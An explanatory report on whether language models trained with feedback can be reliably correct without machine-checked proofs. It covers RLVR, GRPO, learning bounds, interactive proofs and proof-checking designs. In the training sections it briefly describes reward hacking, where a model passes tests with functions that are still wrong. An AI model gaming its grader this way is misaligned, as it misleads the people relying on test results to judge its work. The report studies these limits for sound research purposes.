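# Can models trained on feedback be reliably correct without formal verification of their answers?

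## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one short piece at a time. Its developers train it first on a huge collection of text, then on feedback about whether its answers succeed. Such models now get most everyday programming questions right, but their wrong answers tend to look much like their right ones. Researchers disagree about whether more and better feedback can make a model reliably correct, or whether each answer that matters needs a machine-checked proof.

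A small programming example introduces most of the terms. A programmer asks a model for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. The model returns a dozen lines of code, and the programmer needs a reason to accept them.

A model's record is one reason to believe that a function it wrote is correct. If 999 of its last 1,000 functions were correct, this one probably is too, and the programmer can conclude that without reading it.

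Another reason is that the function passed twenty tests, which is evidence about the function itself. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) treats compiling and running a program as a small deduction, which establishes that the program returns a particular output for a particular input within a certain number of steps. Twenty tests establish twenty such facts. But there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ lists of just ten 32-bit numbers, and for nearly all of them the programmer is guessing that the function behaves as it did in the tests.

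The guess can fail on code this simple. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a function that ChatGPT wrote to return, in sorted order, the elements that two lists have in common. The function sorted the elements but then, in its last line, turned the result into a set, which keeps no order. It still passed all of its tests in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, because short sets of small numbers often come out in order by accident. HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. When Liu and colleagues raised that to about 764, the measured pass rates of the 26 models they tried fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. Those models are old now, but researchers still use tests to define correctness. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) counts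 a function as correct if it passes all the hidden tests in the enlarged set.

The remaining reason is that a proof checker has accepted a proof that the function sorts every list, including those nobody will ever try.

### How the model comes to write the function

The model in this example is end-to-end, meaning that one trained network maps the request to the code with no hand-written reasoning stage in between. An older tool for the same job might search through candidate programs using rules its designers wrote. The model is also predictive. At each step it outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software around it picks one, appends it and repeats.

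Pre-training sets those probabilities. The network reads text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, θ, to make the piece that came next more probable. The training minimises −Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the piece at position t. The formula has no term for sorting, but the training text contains many sorting functions, so the network learns to write probable ones, which can include common bugs. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) traces the plausible but false statements that models produce to this objective, which favours likelihood over truth.

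Fine-tuning means training the finished network further on something narrower. Fine-tuning on examples applies the same formula to different text. The developers collect requests with good solutions, and the network learns to make those solutions more probable, so it is still learning to imitate.

Fine-tuning on feedback doesn't require an example solution to imitate. For example, a model might write sixteen sorting functions for the same request. A grader scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring functions more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The grader can be an answer key, a test suite, a person or another model. When it is a program that checks each answer and returns the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general scheme,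 in which a model learns from whether a verifier accepts its output, and describes RLVR as that scheme plus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international report of that name, a growing share of models' improvement comes from training after pre-training. The article also calls the performance of general-purpose systems uneven and unreliable.

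For the sorting function, the grader might return 1 if all twenty tests pass and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability that the model's function passes all twenty. The programmer wants a correct function, so this helps only to the extent that the tests catch wrong ones. If the tests miss some errors, a model can raise its score by writing functions that pass but sort incorrectly, which is called reward hacking.

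Feedback can be given on the result or on each step. Suppose that before writing the code, the model says it will find the smallest element, move it to the front, and repeat on the rest. A grader of results runs the finished code and ignores this reasoning, while a grader of steps marks each sentence of it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) discusses training methods in terms of this distinction. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains that if only results are graded, a solution with flawed reasoning earns the full reward when its final answer is right by luck.

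How much this matters depends on the subject. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two kinds of feedback for training learned verifiers, models that judge whether a solution is correct. On mathematics problems, step feedback did better at every amount of data. The paper identifies false positives, wrong solutions that the grader accepts, as the main weakness of checking final answers, but notes that its problem set may exaggerate them. According to the 2022 work, the two kinds of feedback would probably agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, since a wrong step there usually spoils the answer. Training with either kind changes how probable a correct function is, but adds nothing to the function that a user could check afterwards.

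### Specification, proof and proof checker

A proof that the function is right needs an exact statement of what "right" means. That statement, in a formal language, is the specification. For sorting it has two clauses:

- The output is in order: for any positions i < j, outputᵢ ≤ outputⱼ.
- The output is a rearrangement of the input: every value occurs as often in one as in the other.

The second condition is easy to leave out. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, that without it any sorted list will pass. A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list would then count as a correct sorting function.

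Even the full specification does not constrain speed. Zhao and colleagues note that bubble sort and merge sort both meet it, although bubble sort is far slower on a long list. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) encountered this problem with *Djinnlang*, a language in which the programmer writes only specifications and a model supplies the code and the proofs. They gave the same three specifications to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Both models met all 256 proof obligations, but on some inputs one model's verified programs ran hundreds of times slower than the other's, because the specifications did not cover speed.

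A specification can also differ from what the user had in mind. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request to create a file at a certain path, which leaves out the file's contents, owner and permissions. No formal guarantee can cover an intention the user never expressed, and even an expressed intention can be mistranslated into the specification. Two lines are enough to specify sorting, but for a whole application, Cade Metz of The New York Times reports, someone must first write down how the software should behave, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

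The proof concerns a function that sorts a list the way a card player arranges a hand. In each round, it takes the next number and inserts it where it belongs among those already in order. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however many rounds have passed. Here the invariant is that after k rounds, the first k numbers are in order and the whole list is still a rearrangement of the input. This is trivially true before the first round. If it is true after k rounds, inserting the next number in the right place keeps it true after k + 1. After the last round, k equals the length of the list, so the whole list is in order and is a rearrangement of the input, as the specification requires. These three steps prove the function correct for lists of every length, not only for the twenty lists tested.

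In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. The proof checker is the conventional program that does this, such as the kernel of Lean, a language for writing mathematics and programs with proofs. The check does not depend on how the model found the proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* calls the model a statistical proposer and the checker a deductive verifier, and observes that the check is equally good if the proposer was a lucky guesser.

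The checker is also software, and Henniger and colleagues concede that a bug in it would leave the user relying on an unsupervised model. The checker can also reject a correct function. In AlgoVeri, correct code with a gap in its proof counts as a failure, so a user who accepts only proven functions will discard some correct ones.

### Average-case and per-answer correctness

Amit and colleagues define accuracy in the usual way for machine learning. Let μ be a distribution over inputs, roughly the mix of requests that come in, and let F*(x) be the correct answer to input x. A model F is α-correct if

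Pr[y = F*(x)] ≥ α, with x drawn from μ and y drawn from F(x).

So α describes a model together with a mix of requests, and it may change with the mix even if the model stays the same. It measures average-case correctness, not whether a particular answer is correct. Amit and colleagues imagine a student who asks an algebra question of a model that scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. The model answers 42, and its benchmark score is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

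If a model writes correct functions 99.9% of the time, a batch of 1,000 will contain one bad function on average. The chance of at least one is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. The accuracy figure doesn't show which functions are wrong, so a programmer can either check all 1,000 or accept the risk.

The 99.9% is a rate over requests, so it also doesn't measure how often a bad function fails once it is in use. A function that mishandles repeated values fails on every list that contains them.

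*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a model on a record of right and wrong answers to predict whether a particular answer is correct. Such a model might replace a single estimate of 99.9% for every function with 99.99% for most and 90% for a few, so a programmer would know which to check first. But each estimate is still an average over all the functions that received the same score.

Per-answer correctness means a guarantee, or at least a check, that applies to a particular answer. A formal proof is the strict form. Tests also count, since they run on the specific function being checked, though passing them guarantees little. The distinction between average and per-answer correctness therefore differs from the distinction between training and proof, and much of the disagreement is about what lies between training and proof.

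### The model, the grader and the answer

The phrase "a verified AI system" can refer to three different things.

Someone might verify the model by proving that the network gives the right output for every input. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) does this for very small trained blocks, proving them correct for problems of every size. Its checks also reject a block that, when left to run until it settled, had been right on all 3,000 random cases. A whole model that writes code on request is very different from these blocks.

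Another option is to verify the grader used in training. Amit and colleagues require a hand-written verifier that has been proved sound, meaning that it will almost never accept a wrong answer. That guarantee holds on every input, but their guarantee for the model that learns from the verifier holds only on average.

Or someone might verify each answer on delivery. The sorting function arrives with its proof, and the checker runs before anyone uses the code.

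People easily confuse formal verification during training with formal verification of a model's answers. A company could train a model with Lean as the grader, then release it as an assistant that writes sorting functions without proofs. This report's question is about the answers users receive, so that assistant counts as working without formal verification.

### How reliable is reliable enough

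"Reliable" has no single threshold, and the sorting function shows why. Suppose it gets one list in a thousand wrong.

In a search aid, a model orders results by relevance. In one search in a thousand, a good result appears too far down the page. The user then scrolls or searches again, so hardly anyone would pay for a proof to prevent the error.

In a payment system, it sorts the day's transactions by time, and their order determines which accounts go overdrawn and owe a fee. With a million accounts, about a thousand are wrong each night. The tolerable error rate is far lower than for search, but perhaps not zero, because the bank can find and reverse many of these errors at a cost.

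In a flight control system, it sorts the readings of three duplicate sensors so that the computer can take the middle one and ignore a sensor that has failed. If it sorts fifty times a second, it gets the order wrong about every twenty seconds, and any of these errors could pass the failed sensor's reading to the controls. Nobody can undo the result. Zhang and colleagues list aerospace, driving and medical devices among the fields that use formal methods because failure there is intolerable.

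A claim that training makes models reliable, or fails to, can be tested only if it specifies a use and an error rate. There are three positions. The first is that training on good enough feedback can push the error rate below what a given use tolerates, so the answers can be used without further checks. The second is that a low average error rate doesn't protect someone who gets a wrong answer, so every answer that matters needs a machine-checked proof. The third is that it is enough to check each answer informally, using tests, human reviewers or a second model, such as the graders in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), which are told to check, among other things, whether an induction proves its base case.

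## The case that training on feedback is enough

In 2025 the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students write proofs for six hard problems, invited OpenAI to enter a version of the contest in the formal proof language Lean. OpenAI declined. Noam Brown, a researcher on OpenAI's olympiad team, explained that they were working on "general reasoning in natural language without the constraints of Lean" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Their model wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, and three former medallists agreed that it had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

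The team explained the choice at more length in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Brown had spent years on programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy that could each do only one thing, and he didn't want to build another. His colleague Alexander Wei called Lean "a little bit more narrow", because informal reasoning can handle much more than anyone can formalise. A legal argument or a medical diagnosis has no specification for a proof to meet, but people can still tell better ones from worse ones, and some training methods need only those judgements.

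Researchers elsewhere have taken a similar approach. Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad system worked on problems that people had first translated into a formal language, and it took up to three days on some of them. According to Willison, its 2025 successor read and answered the problems in natural language within the time limit, after reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving data. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said that the reinforcement learning system behind the company's olympiad model had also helped to train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. However, in posts collected in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, Brown says that the training included curated, high-quality mathematics data.

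In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, says that one mistake ruins a long proof, so a model that can write such proofs must be able to find and fix its own errors. He expects this ability to carry over to other sciences because the training methods are general.

None of these researchers calls formal proof useless. When the Sequoia interviewer asked whether informal checking at scale could now match or surpass formal verification, Brown said that this was the wrong conclusion and that the two could work better together. OpenAI has since combined them, releasing a Lean formalisation with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The claim that training makes further checks unnecessary therefore goes further than the best-known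 practitioners of that training do.

### The training loop

As in the earlier example of the sixteen sorting functions, the developers sample several answers to a question, grade them and make the better ones more likely. They then repeat this with the updated model, which produces different answers.

The simplest way to train on feedback is to fine-tune a model on its own correct answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-J, a language model that is small by today's standards. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning whenever the answer matched the key. In each round, they fine-tuned the original model on what they had kept, then used the improved model to produce the next batch. GPT-J initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right, even with worked examples in its prompt. After 16 rounds,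 it got 89.5% of additions right on numbers of up to five digits. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 sums without reasoning reached 76.3%.

STaR is a form of expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced for the board game Hex. A slow search program, the expert, looks ahead to find good moves, and a fast network, the apprentice, learns to imitate them. The improved network then guides the search, which finds better moves for the network to imitate. STaR uses an answer key in place of the expert to filter what the model learns from.

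Zelikman and colleagues show that this filtering approximates a gradient step on the expected number of right answers. If the model writes reasoning r and answer y′ to question x, whose true answer is y, the gradient is the average of

1(y′ = y) · ∇ log p(r, y′ | x).

The first factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong answers drop out. The model therefore learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, and the loop stops improving it. To fix this, the researchers gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on the result as if there had been no hint.

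Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed, learns from wrong answers too. It compares each answer with the others to the same question. If the rewards in a group are r₁, …, r_G, answer i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

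Suppose the model writes eight sorting functions, and six pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each function that passed has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each that failed has −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.73. The two failures together weigh as much as the six successes. If only one function had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success on a hard question counts for much more than a routine one.

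Besides the usual penalty for drift, DeepSeek's version caps the benefit of changing an answer's probability too much in one update.

### Why the errors fall

Training on feedback uses the model's own answers, so it can reduce mistakes that may never appear in the human-written text used for imitation. If the model often writes functions that fail when a list contains repeated values, that bug keeps appearing in the answers it is trained on, and each update makes it less likely.

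The loop can also teach a model to recheck its work. The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), which describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero without any worked examples of reasoning. A program rewarded right answers and the correct layout, regardless of how the model reached the answers. It graded about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised it to 86.7%.

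DeepSeek did not reward the model for checking its work, but the model's answers grew longer and began to include checks. In one example, the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "wait", and goes back over its derivation. When the model catches a mistake, its final answer is more likely to be correct, and GRPO then reinforces the whole text, including the check. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training.

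DeepSeek left learned reward models out of R1's reasoning training because it had found them prone to reward hacking. Even so, Nature Asia reports that the researchers wanted further work on the reward process to make reasoning and results reliable. One researcher told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), that R1 might have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models that year.

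Models have improved a great deal since. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, credit RLVR with substantially improving models' reasoning and note that the best models now score close to the maximum on AIME. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed the 2026 olympiad under a standard that gave no points to a proof missing an essential step. We can't tell from contest scores how much of the improvement came from feedback and how much from a larger network or better pre-training, so they are weaker evidence for the method than DeepSeek's before-and-after comparison.

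Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves reasoning itself or only makes a model more likely to give right answers it could already give sometimes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this debate and take the first view in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Even the second effect would make a model more reliable. A model that used to solve a problem in 60% of attempts and now solves it in 99% makes far fewer errors, even if it has learned nothing new.

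### Learning to decline

A model can also avoid an error by not answering. OpenAI's olympiad model used a lot of computation on the sixth problem and then returned "no answer". Brown told Sequoia that professors had often complained that earlier models gave convincing but wrong answers to questions they couldn't solve, and that finding the errors took careful reading. One Stanford mathematician had been sending him the same unsolved problem with each new release. The olympiad model couldn't solve it either, but it was the first to respond that it couldn't.

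OpenAI has published little about how it trained the model, but a simple change to the reward shows how feedback could have this effect. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn 0, guessing never lowers the score and sometimes raises it. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses 9 points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than 0.9. With a penalty of 99, the threshold is 0.99. Developers can choose how sure the model should be before it answers, and users get fewer but more reliable answers.

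This works only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei called this ability an early sign of progress, but said of ChatGPT at the time that models "don't reliably know when they don't know". Brown claimed that the olympiad model admits ignorance "at least more frequently".

### How much feedback a low error rate needs

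Learning theory offers some support for the idea that enough data can bring errors as low as anyone wants. The standard result is the PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct". Suppose a learner chooses a function from a finite set H, and the function it chooses is right on all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs is then at most ε, provided that

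m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The proof starts with a function whose error rate is above ε. It gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such functions, so the chance that any of them gets all m examples right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

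For example, if H is all programs of 1,000 bits, then ln|H| ≈ 693, and 99% confidence makes ln(1/δ) ≈ 4.6. An error rate of 1% then takes about 70,000 examples, 0.1% takes 700,000 and 0.01% takes 7 million. The data needed grow as 1/ε, so an error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many examples. Raising confidence from 99% to 99.9999% takes only about 1.3% more examples. Someone who believes in training can conclude that any error rate above zero is achievable in principle, and that the number of examples needed grows steadily rather than explosively as the error rate falls.

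The bound depends on strong assumptions. The training examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use, and every grade must be correct. The learner must also find a function that is right on every training example. If H contains no perfect function, the usual bound grows as 1/ε² instead, where ε is now the gap in error rate between the chosen function and the best one in H.

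The bound is also useless as a guarantee for a large network. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has ln|H| of about 11 billion, so the bound requires about 11 trillion examples for an error rate of 0.1%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on about 330,000 questions, counting repeats. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, and networks often do well with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't explain why. It supports the expectation that more feedback lowers the error rate, but doesn't certify the error rate of any actual model.

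### When almost every answer is right

The case for training is weakest where the model is already very good. GRPO learns from differences in score within a group, so if all eight answers are right, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 0. (Developers add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one failure is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. The model therefore learns nothing from more than 99 groups in 100, though each one uses computation.

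A failure that does turn up gets extra weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when nearly all the answers in a group agree. If one answer in eight fails, its advantage is −2.65. If two fail, each has an advantage of −1.73. But the extra weight doesn't make up for how rarely failures occur. Kim and colleagues show that the strength of the signal from a question scales with √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy on it. At 99.9% accuracy, the signal is about a sixteenth as strong as at 50%.

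More training on the same questions may not help with new ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model went through a set of mathematics problems twenty times, giving eight answers to each problem on every pass. The share of the training weight on problems with seven or eight right answers rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. The model kept getting more reliable on the training problems, but its accuracy on held-out test problems had largely levelled off early in the run.

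One reply is to find the model's failures and train on them. Kim and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 mathematics questions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model failed between one and seven times on 2,147 of the questions. For each of these, they cut off one wrong answer partway and trained the model to continue from there to a correct answer. They chose the cut so that the model recovered about half the time, which is where the training signal is strongest.

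Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same 2,147 questions reached only 40.7%, which suggests that the model could still learn from these questions but that the usual sampling rarely produced anything it could learn from. A second round with new failures improved results further. A small drawback was that the model also became somewhat more likely to abandon a good start.

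This is encouraging, but the failure rates on those questions ran from about 0.8% to 5.5%, well above 0.1%. Another 2,455 questions produced no failures in 128 attempts, so the method had none to use. At a failure rate of 0.1%, finding one failure takes 1,000 answers on average. Finding one for each of 7,500 questions would take 7.5 million answers, not much more than DeepSeek graded for R1-Zero. At a rate of one in a million, it would take 7.5 billion.

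Larger groups also help, by giving each failure more weight in training. At the 0.1% failure rate, about 12% of groups of 128 answers contain a failure, and about 63% of groups of 1,000 do. The developers still have to generate 1,000 answers, on average, for each failure they find. But a single failure in a group of 1,000 has an advantage of −31.6, so it counts about twelve times as much as it would in a group of eight.

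The other reply is to set harder tasks, on which the model still fails often. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, training on 2,147 new questions that the model got right about half the time raised its average to 44.0%, almost as much as the mined failures did. Kim and colleagues warn that such questions become harder and more expensive to collect as models improve. Practice on hard problems should also make a model more careful on easy ones, but the experiment doesn't test this. Its benchmarks measure how many difficult problems a model can solve, not whether its failures on everyday requests fall from one in a thousand to one in a million.

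### The argument from precedent

People already rely on a lot of work that nobody has formally proved correct. Hospitals let surgeons operate based on their training, examinations and past results. Mathematicians accept most new theorems after their peers have read the proofs, much as the three medallists read OpenAI's proofs.

Compilers are a closer comparison. Before the sorting function can run, a compiler may have to translate it into processor instructions, and a compiler bug could make a correct function sort incorrectly. Most compilers, including the widely used GCC and Clang, have no machine-checked proof of correctness. CompCert, a C compiler, has one for most of its translation steps, but few programmers use it. If experience is a good enough reason to trust a compiler, it seems arbitrary to demand a proof from a model with an equally good record.

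The comparison does show that trust doesn't require a proof. But GCC's record comes from decades of use by people who report its bugs. A given version normally translates the same code the same way each time, so its developers can reproduce a bug, fix it and add a test in case it returns. A language model may write a different function each time it gets the same request, and further training to remove one error can introduce others. Developers also replace models every few months, so people may start using a new model before anyone has much experience of how it fails.

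## The case for a proof with every answer

Some researchers want a proof with every answer that matters, mainly because a user who can check an answer doesn't need to know how often the model is right. Amit and colleagues imagine Alice, who needs a model's answer where a mistake would be serious. If the answer comes with a proof that she can check easily, the model could be new, badly trained or even built to deceive her, and she would still be safe as long as she discarded every answer that failed the check. She can keep the same checker when the developers replace the model a few months later.

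### Provers and verifiers

The theory behind this goes back to 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier is a fast program that can use random numbers. Amit and colleagues make the prover a model that receives an input x and outputs an answer y. The verifier sends it a series of questions, each of which can depend on the earlier replies, and then accepts or rejects y.

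The verifier has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: there is an honest prover that gets the correct answer F*(x) accepted with probability 1, for every input x.
- Soundness: for every prover, every input x and every wrong answer y, the verifier accepts with probability at most s. The number s is the soundness error.

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test for matrix multiplication that lets a verifier meet the second condition against a prover of any ability. Suppose a model gives C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The verifier picks a column r of n random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about n² steps, while ordinary multiplication takes about n³. The two results always agree if C is right and disagree at least half the time if C is wrong, whichever wrong C the model gave. The chance that a wrong C passes twenty tests with fresh random columns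 is at most 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. The model must give C before it has access to r, since otherwise it could pick a wrong C that happens to agree on that column.

This argument concerns only matrices and random numbers. It doesn't depend on how the model works, what data it learned from or which questions people ask it, so it holds for every model and every input, even if the model has read the verifier's code.

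Soundness doesn't ensure that a model will get anything accepted. For that, Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability:

ver = Pr[the verifier accepts y], with x drawn from μ and y drawn from the model's answers to x.

A model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β. Such a model is at least (β − s)-correct, because wrong answers can add at most s to the acceptance rate. Verifiability, like accuracy, depends on the mix of requests μ, but the verifier's soundness doesn't.

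Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, but for some the honest prover would take impossibly long. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) therefore bases its approach to AI safety on doubly-efficient interactive proofs, in which the honest prover also runs in reasonable time.

### A certificate worked by hand

Amit and colleagues tried the idea on a small problem, the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. With it, the model must supply two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, that make this equation true:

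53 = 1 × 212 − 1 × 159.

The verifier checks the equation and does two divisions, 212 ÷ 53 = 4 and 159 ÷ 53 = 3. Neither leaves a remainder, so 53 is a common divisor. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, and so can't be more than 53.

Both parts of the check are necessary. For an answer of 106, a model could give the true equation 106 = 2 × 212 − 2 × 159, but 106 doesn't divide 159. An answer of 1 would pass both divisions, but no equation would work, because 212 and 159 are multiples of 53, and adding and subtracting copies of them always gives another multiple of 53. No wrong answer has a valid certificate, so the soundness error is zero. The check is also complete because, by Bézout's identity, the greatest common divisor can always be written in this way.

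Checking the certificate takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. Finding its two coefficients takes more work, usually with an extended form of Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly. For 46 and 39, the greatest common divisor is 1, but the certificate is 1 = 13 × 39 − 11 × 46, which is much harder to guess than the answer.

### Training a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, a conventional program produces questions with correct answers and accepted proofs, and the model learns to imitate these texts by making them more probable. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answer and proof, and training makes them more probable if the verifier accepts. The update follows the STaR formula, except that the verifier replaces the answer key, so nobody has to know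 the right answers beforehand. But a model that never produces an acceptable proof learns nothing from this second method, so the researchers start with transcript learning.

Transcript learning needs a supply of accepted proofs. If no fast program can find them, developers can sometimes choose a proof first and construct a question that it answers. Amit and colleagues warn that a model may then learn the quirks of the construction. They also prove that the number of examples needed grows at most with the square of the proof's length, which favours short proofs. However, the theorem assumes a concave training objective, which has no false peaks for training to get stuck on, and neural networks' objectives generally aren't concave.

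In the experiment, a network with 6.3 million parameters was trained from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

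In the last version, the training text showed some steps of Euclid's algorithm before each proof. The model also proved answers that take more steps than the text had shown, so it did more than copy. Runs of this kind took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, while the run with verifier feedback took more than a month.

On 1,000 questions, the model trained only on answers makes about two mistakes, and the user can't tell which answers are wrong. The model in the last row makes about 14, but the verifier rejects all of them, along with about 26 correct answers with faulty proofs. This leaves the user with 960 answers that are certainly right and 40 questions to answer some other way. Someone who can tolerate two undetected errors should still prefer the first model.

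Euclid's algorithm already finds greatest common divisors without error, so the task doesn't require a neural network. The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce proofs along with its answers, but only for a problem where proofs are short and easy to generate. Amit and colleagues also had to train the model for this one task, and they leave to future work a general model that can satisfy many different verifiers.

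### The model proposes, the checker rejects

A general-purpose model can work the same way without special training if a separate program checks what it proposes. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes such a design for planning problems. A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and the possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each. In Blocks World, for example, a robot arm has to restack blocks in a given order and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it.

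The model generates a complete candidate plan, and programs called critics check it. Hard critics check correctness. One, a plan validator called VAL, checks that the actions are possible in the order given and that they reach the goal. Soft critics evaluate style and can be language models. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The feedback may be only that the plan failed, or it may be a full list of the plan's faults. The user receives a plan only if it passes every hard critic.

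The design is as sound as its hard critics, however poor the model's guesses are. Better guesses only make a plan more likely to pass the critics. In Blocks World, GPT-4 alone produced a correct plan for about a third of 600 problems. With feedback from VAL, success rose to 82% within 15 rounds, and in Logistics, a set of delivery problems, it reached 70%. Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that language models can't plan by themselves. Their evidence came from models that are now more than two years old, but the design doesn't depend on that claim, and a better model would need fewer rounds.

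Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* gives AlphaProof as an example of this design. AlphaProof is the part of Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad system that worked in Lean. An unfinished Lean proof has a state, which lists the goals left to prove and what the proof may assume. A command called a tactic changes the state. Suppose the goal is to prove that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every n. The induction tactic replaces this goal with two smaller ones, the first case and the step from n to n + 1. AlphaProof's network proposes tactics, Lean applies them or reports an error, and the search continues from the most promising states until no goals remain. Google DeepMind then used the proofs AlphaProof found to train the network further.

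*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lean accepts a finished proof only if its kernel has checked it, so nobody has to trust the tactics used to build it. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, fully solved four of the six problems, scoring 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof found no proof for the other two.

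A search like this gives a checker more chances to make a mistake than a single answer does. If a randomised verifier accepts one wrong answer in a million, a loop that tries a million wrong answers has about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Lean's kernel doesn't rely on chance, so, bugs aside, repeated attempts don't make it more likely to accept a wrong proof.

### From answers to actions

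Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extend the argument to AI systems that are much more intelligent than people. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check its proofs. People could therefore use the system's designs without knowing whether it shares their aims. The checker can also be small enough for people to inspect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put it at a few hundred lines of code, and compare checking a proof to confirming that something is a needle, which is much easier than finding it in a haystack.

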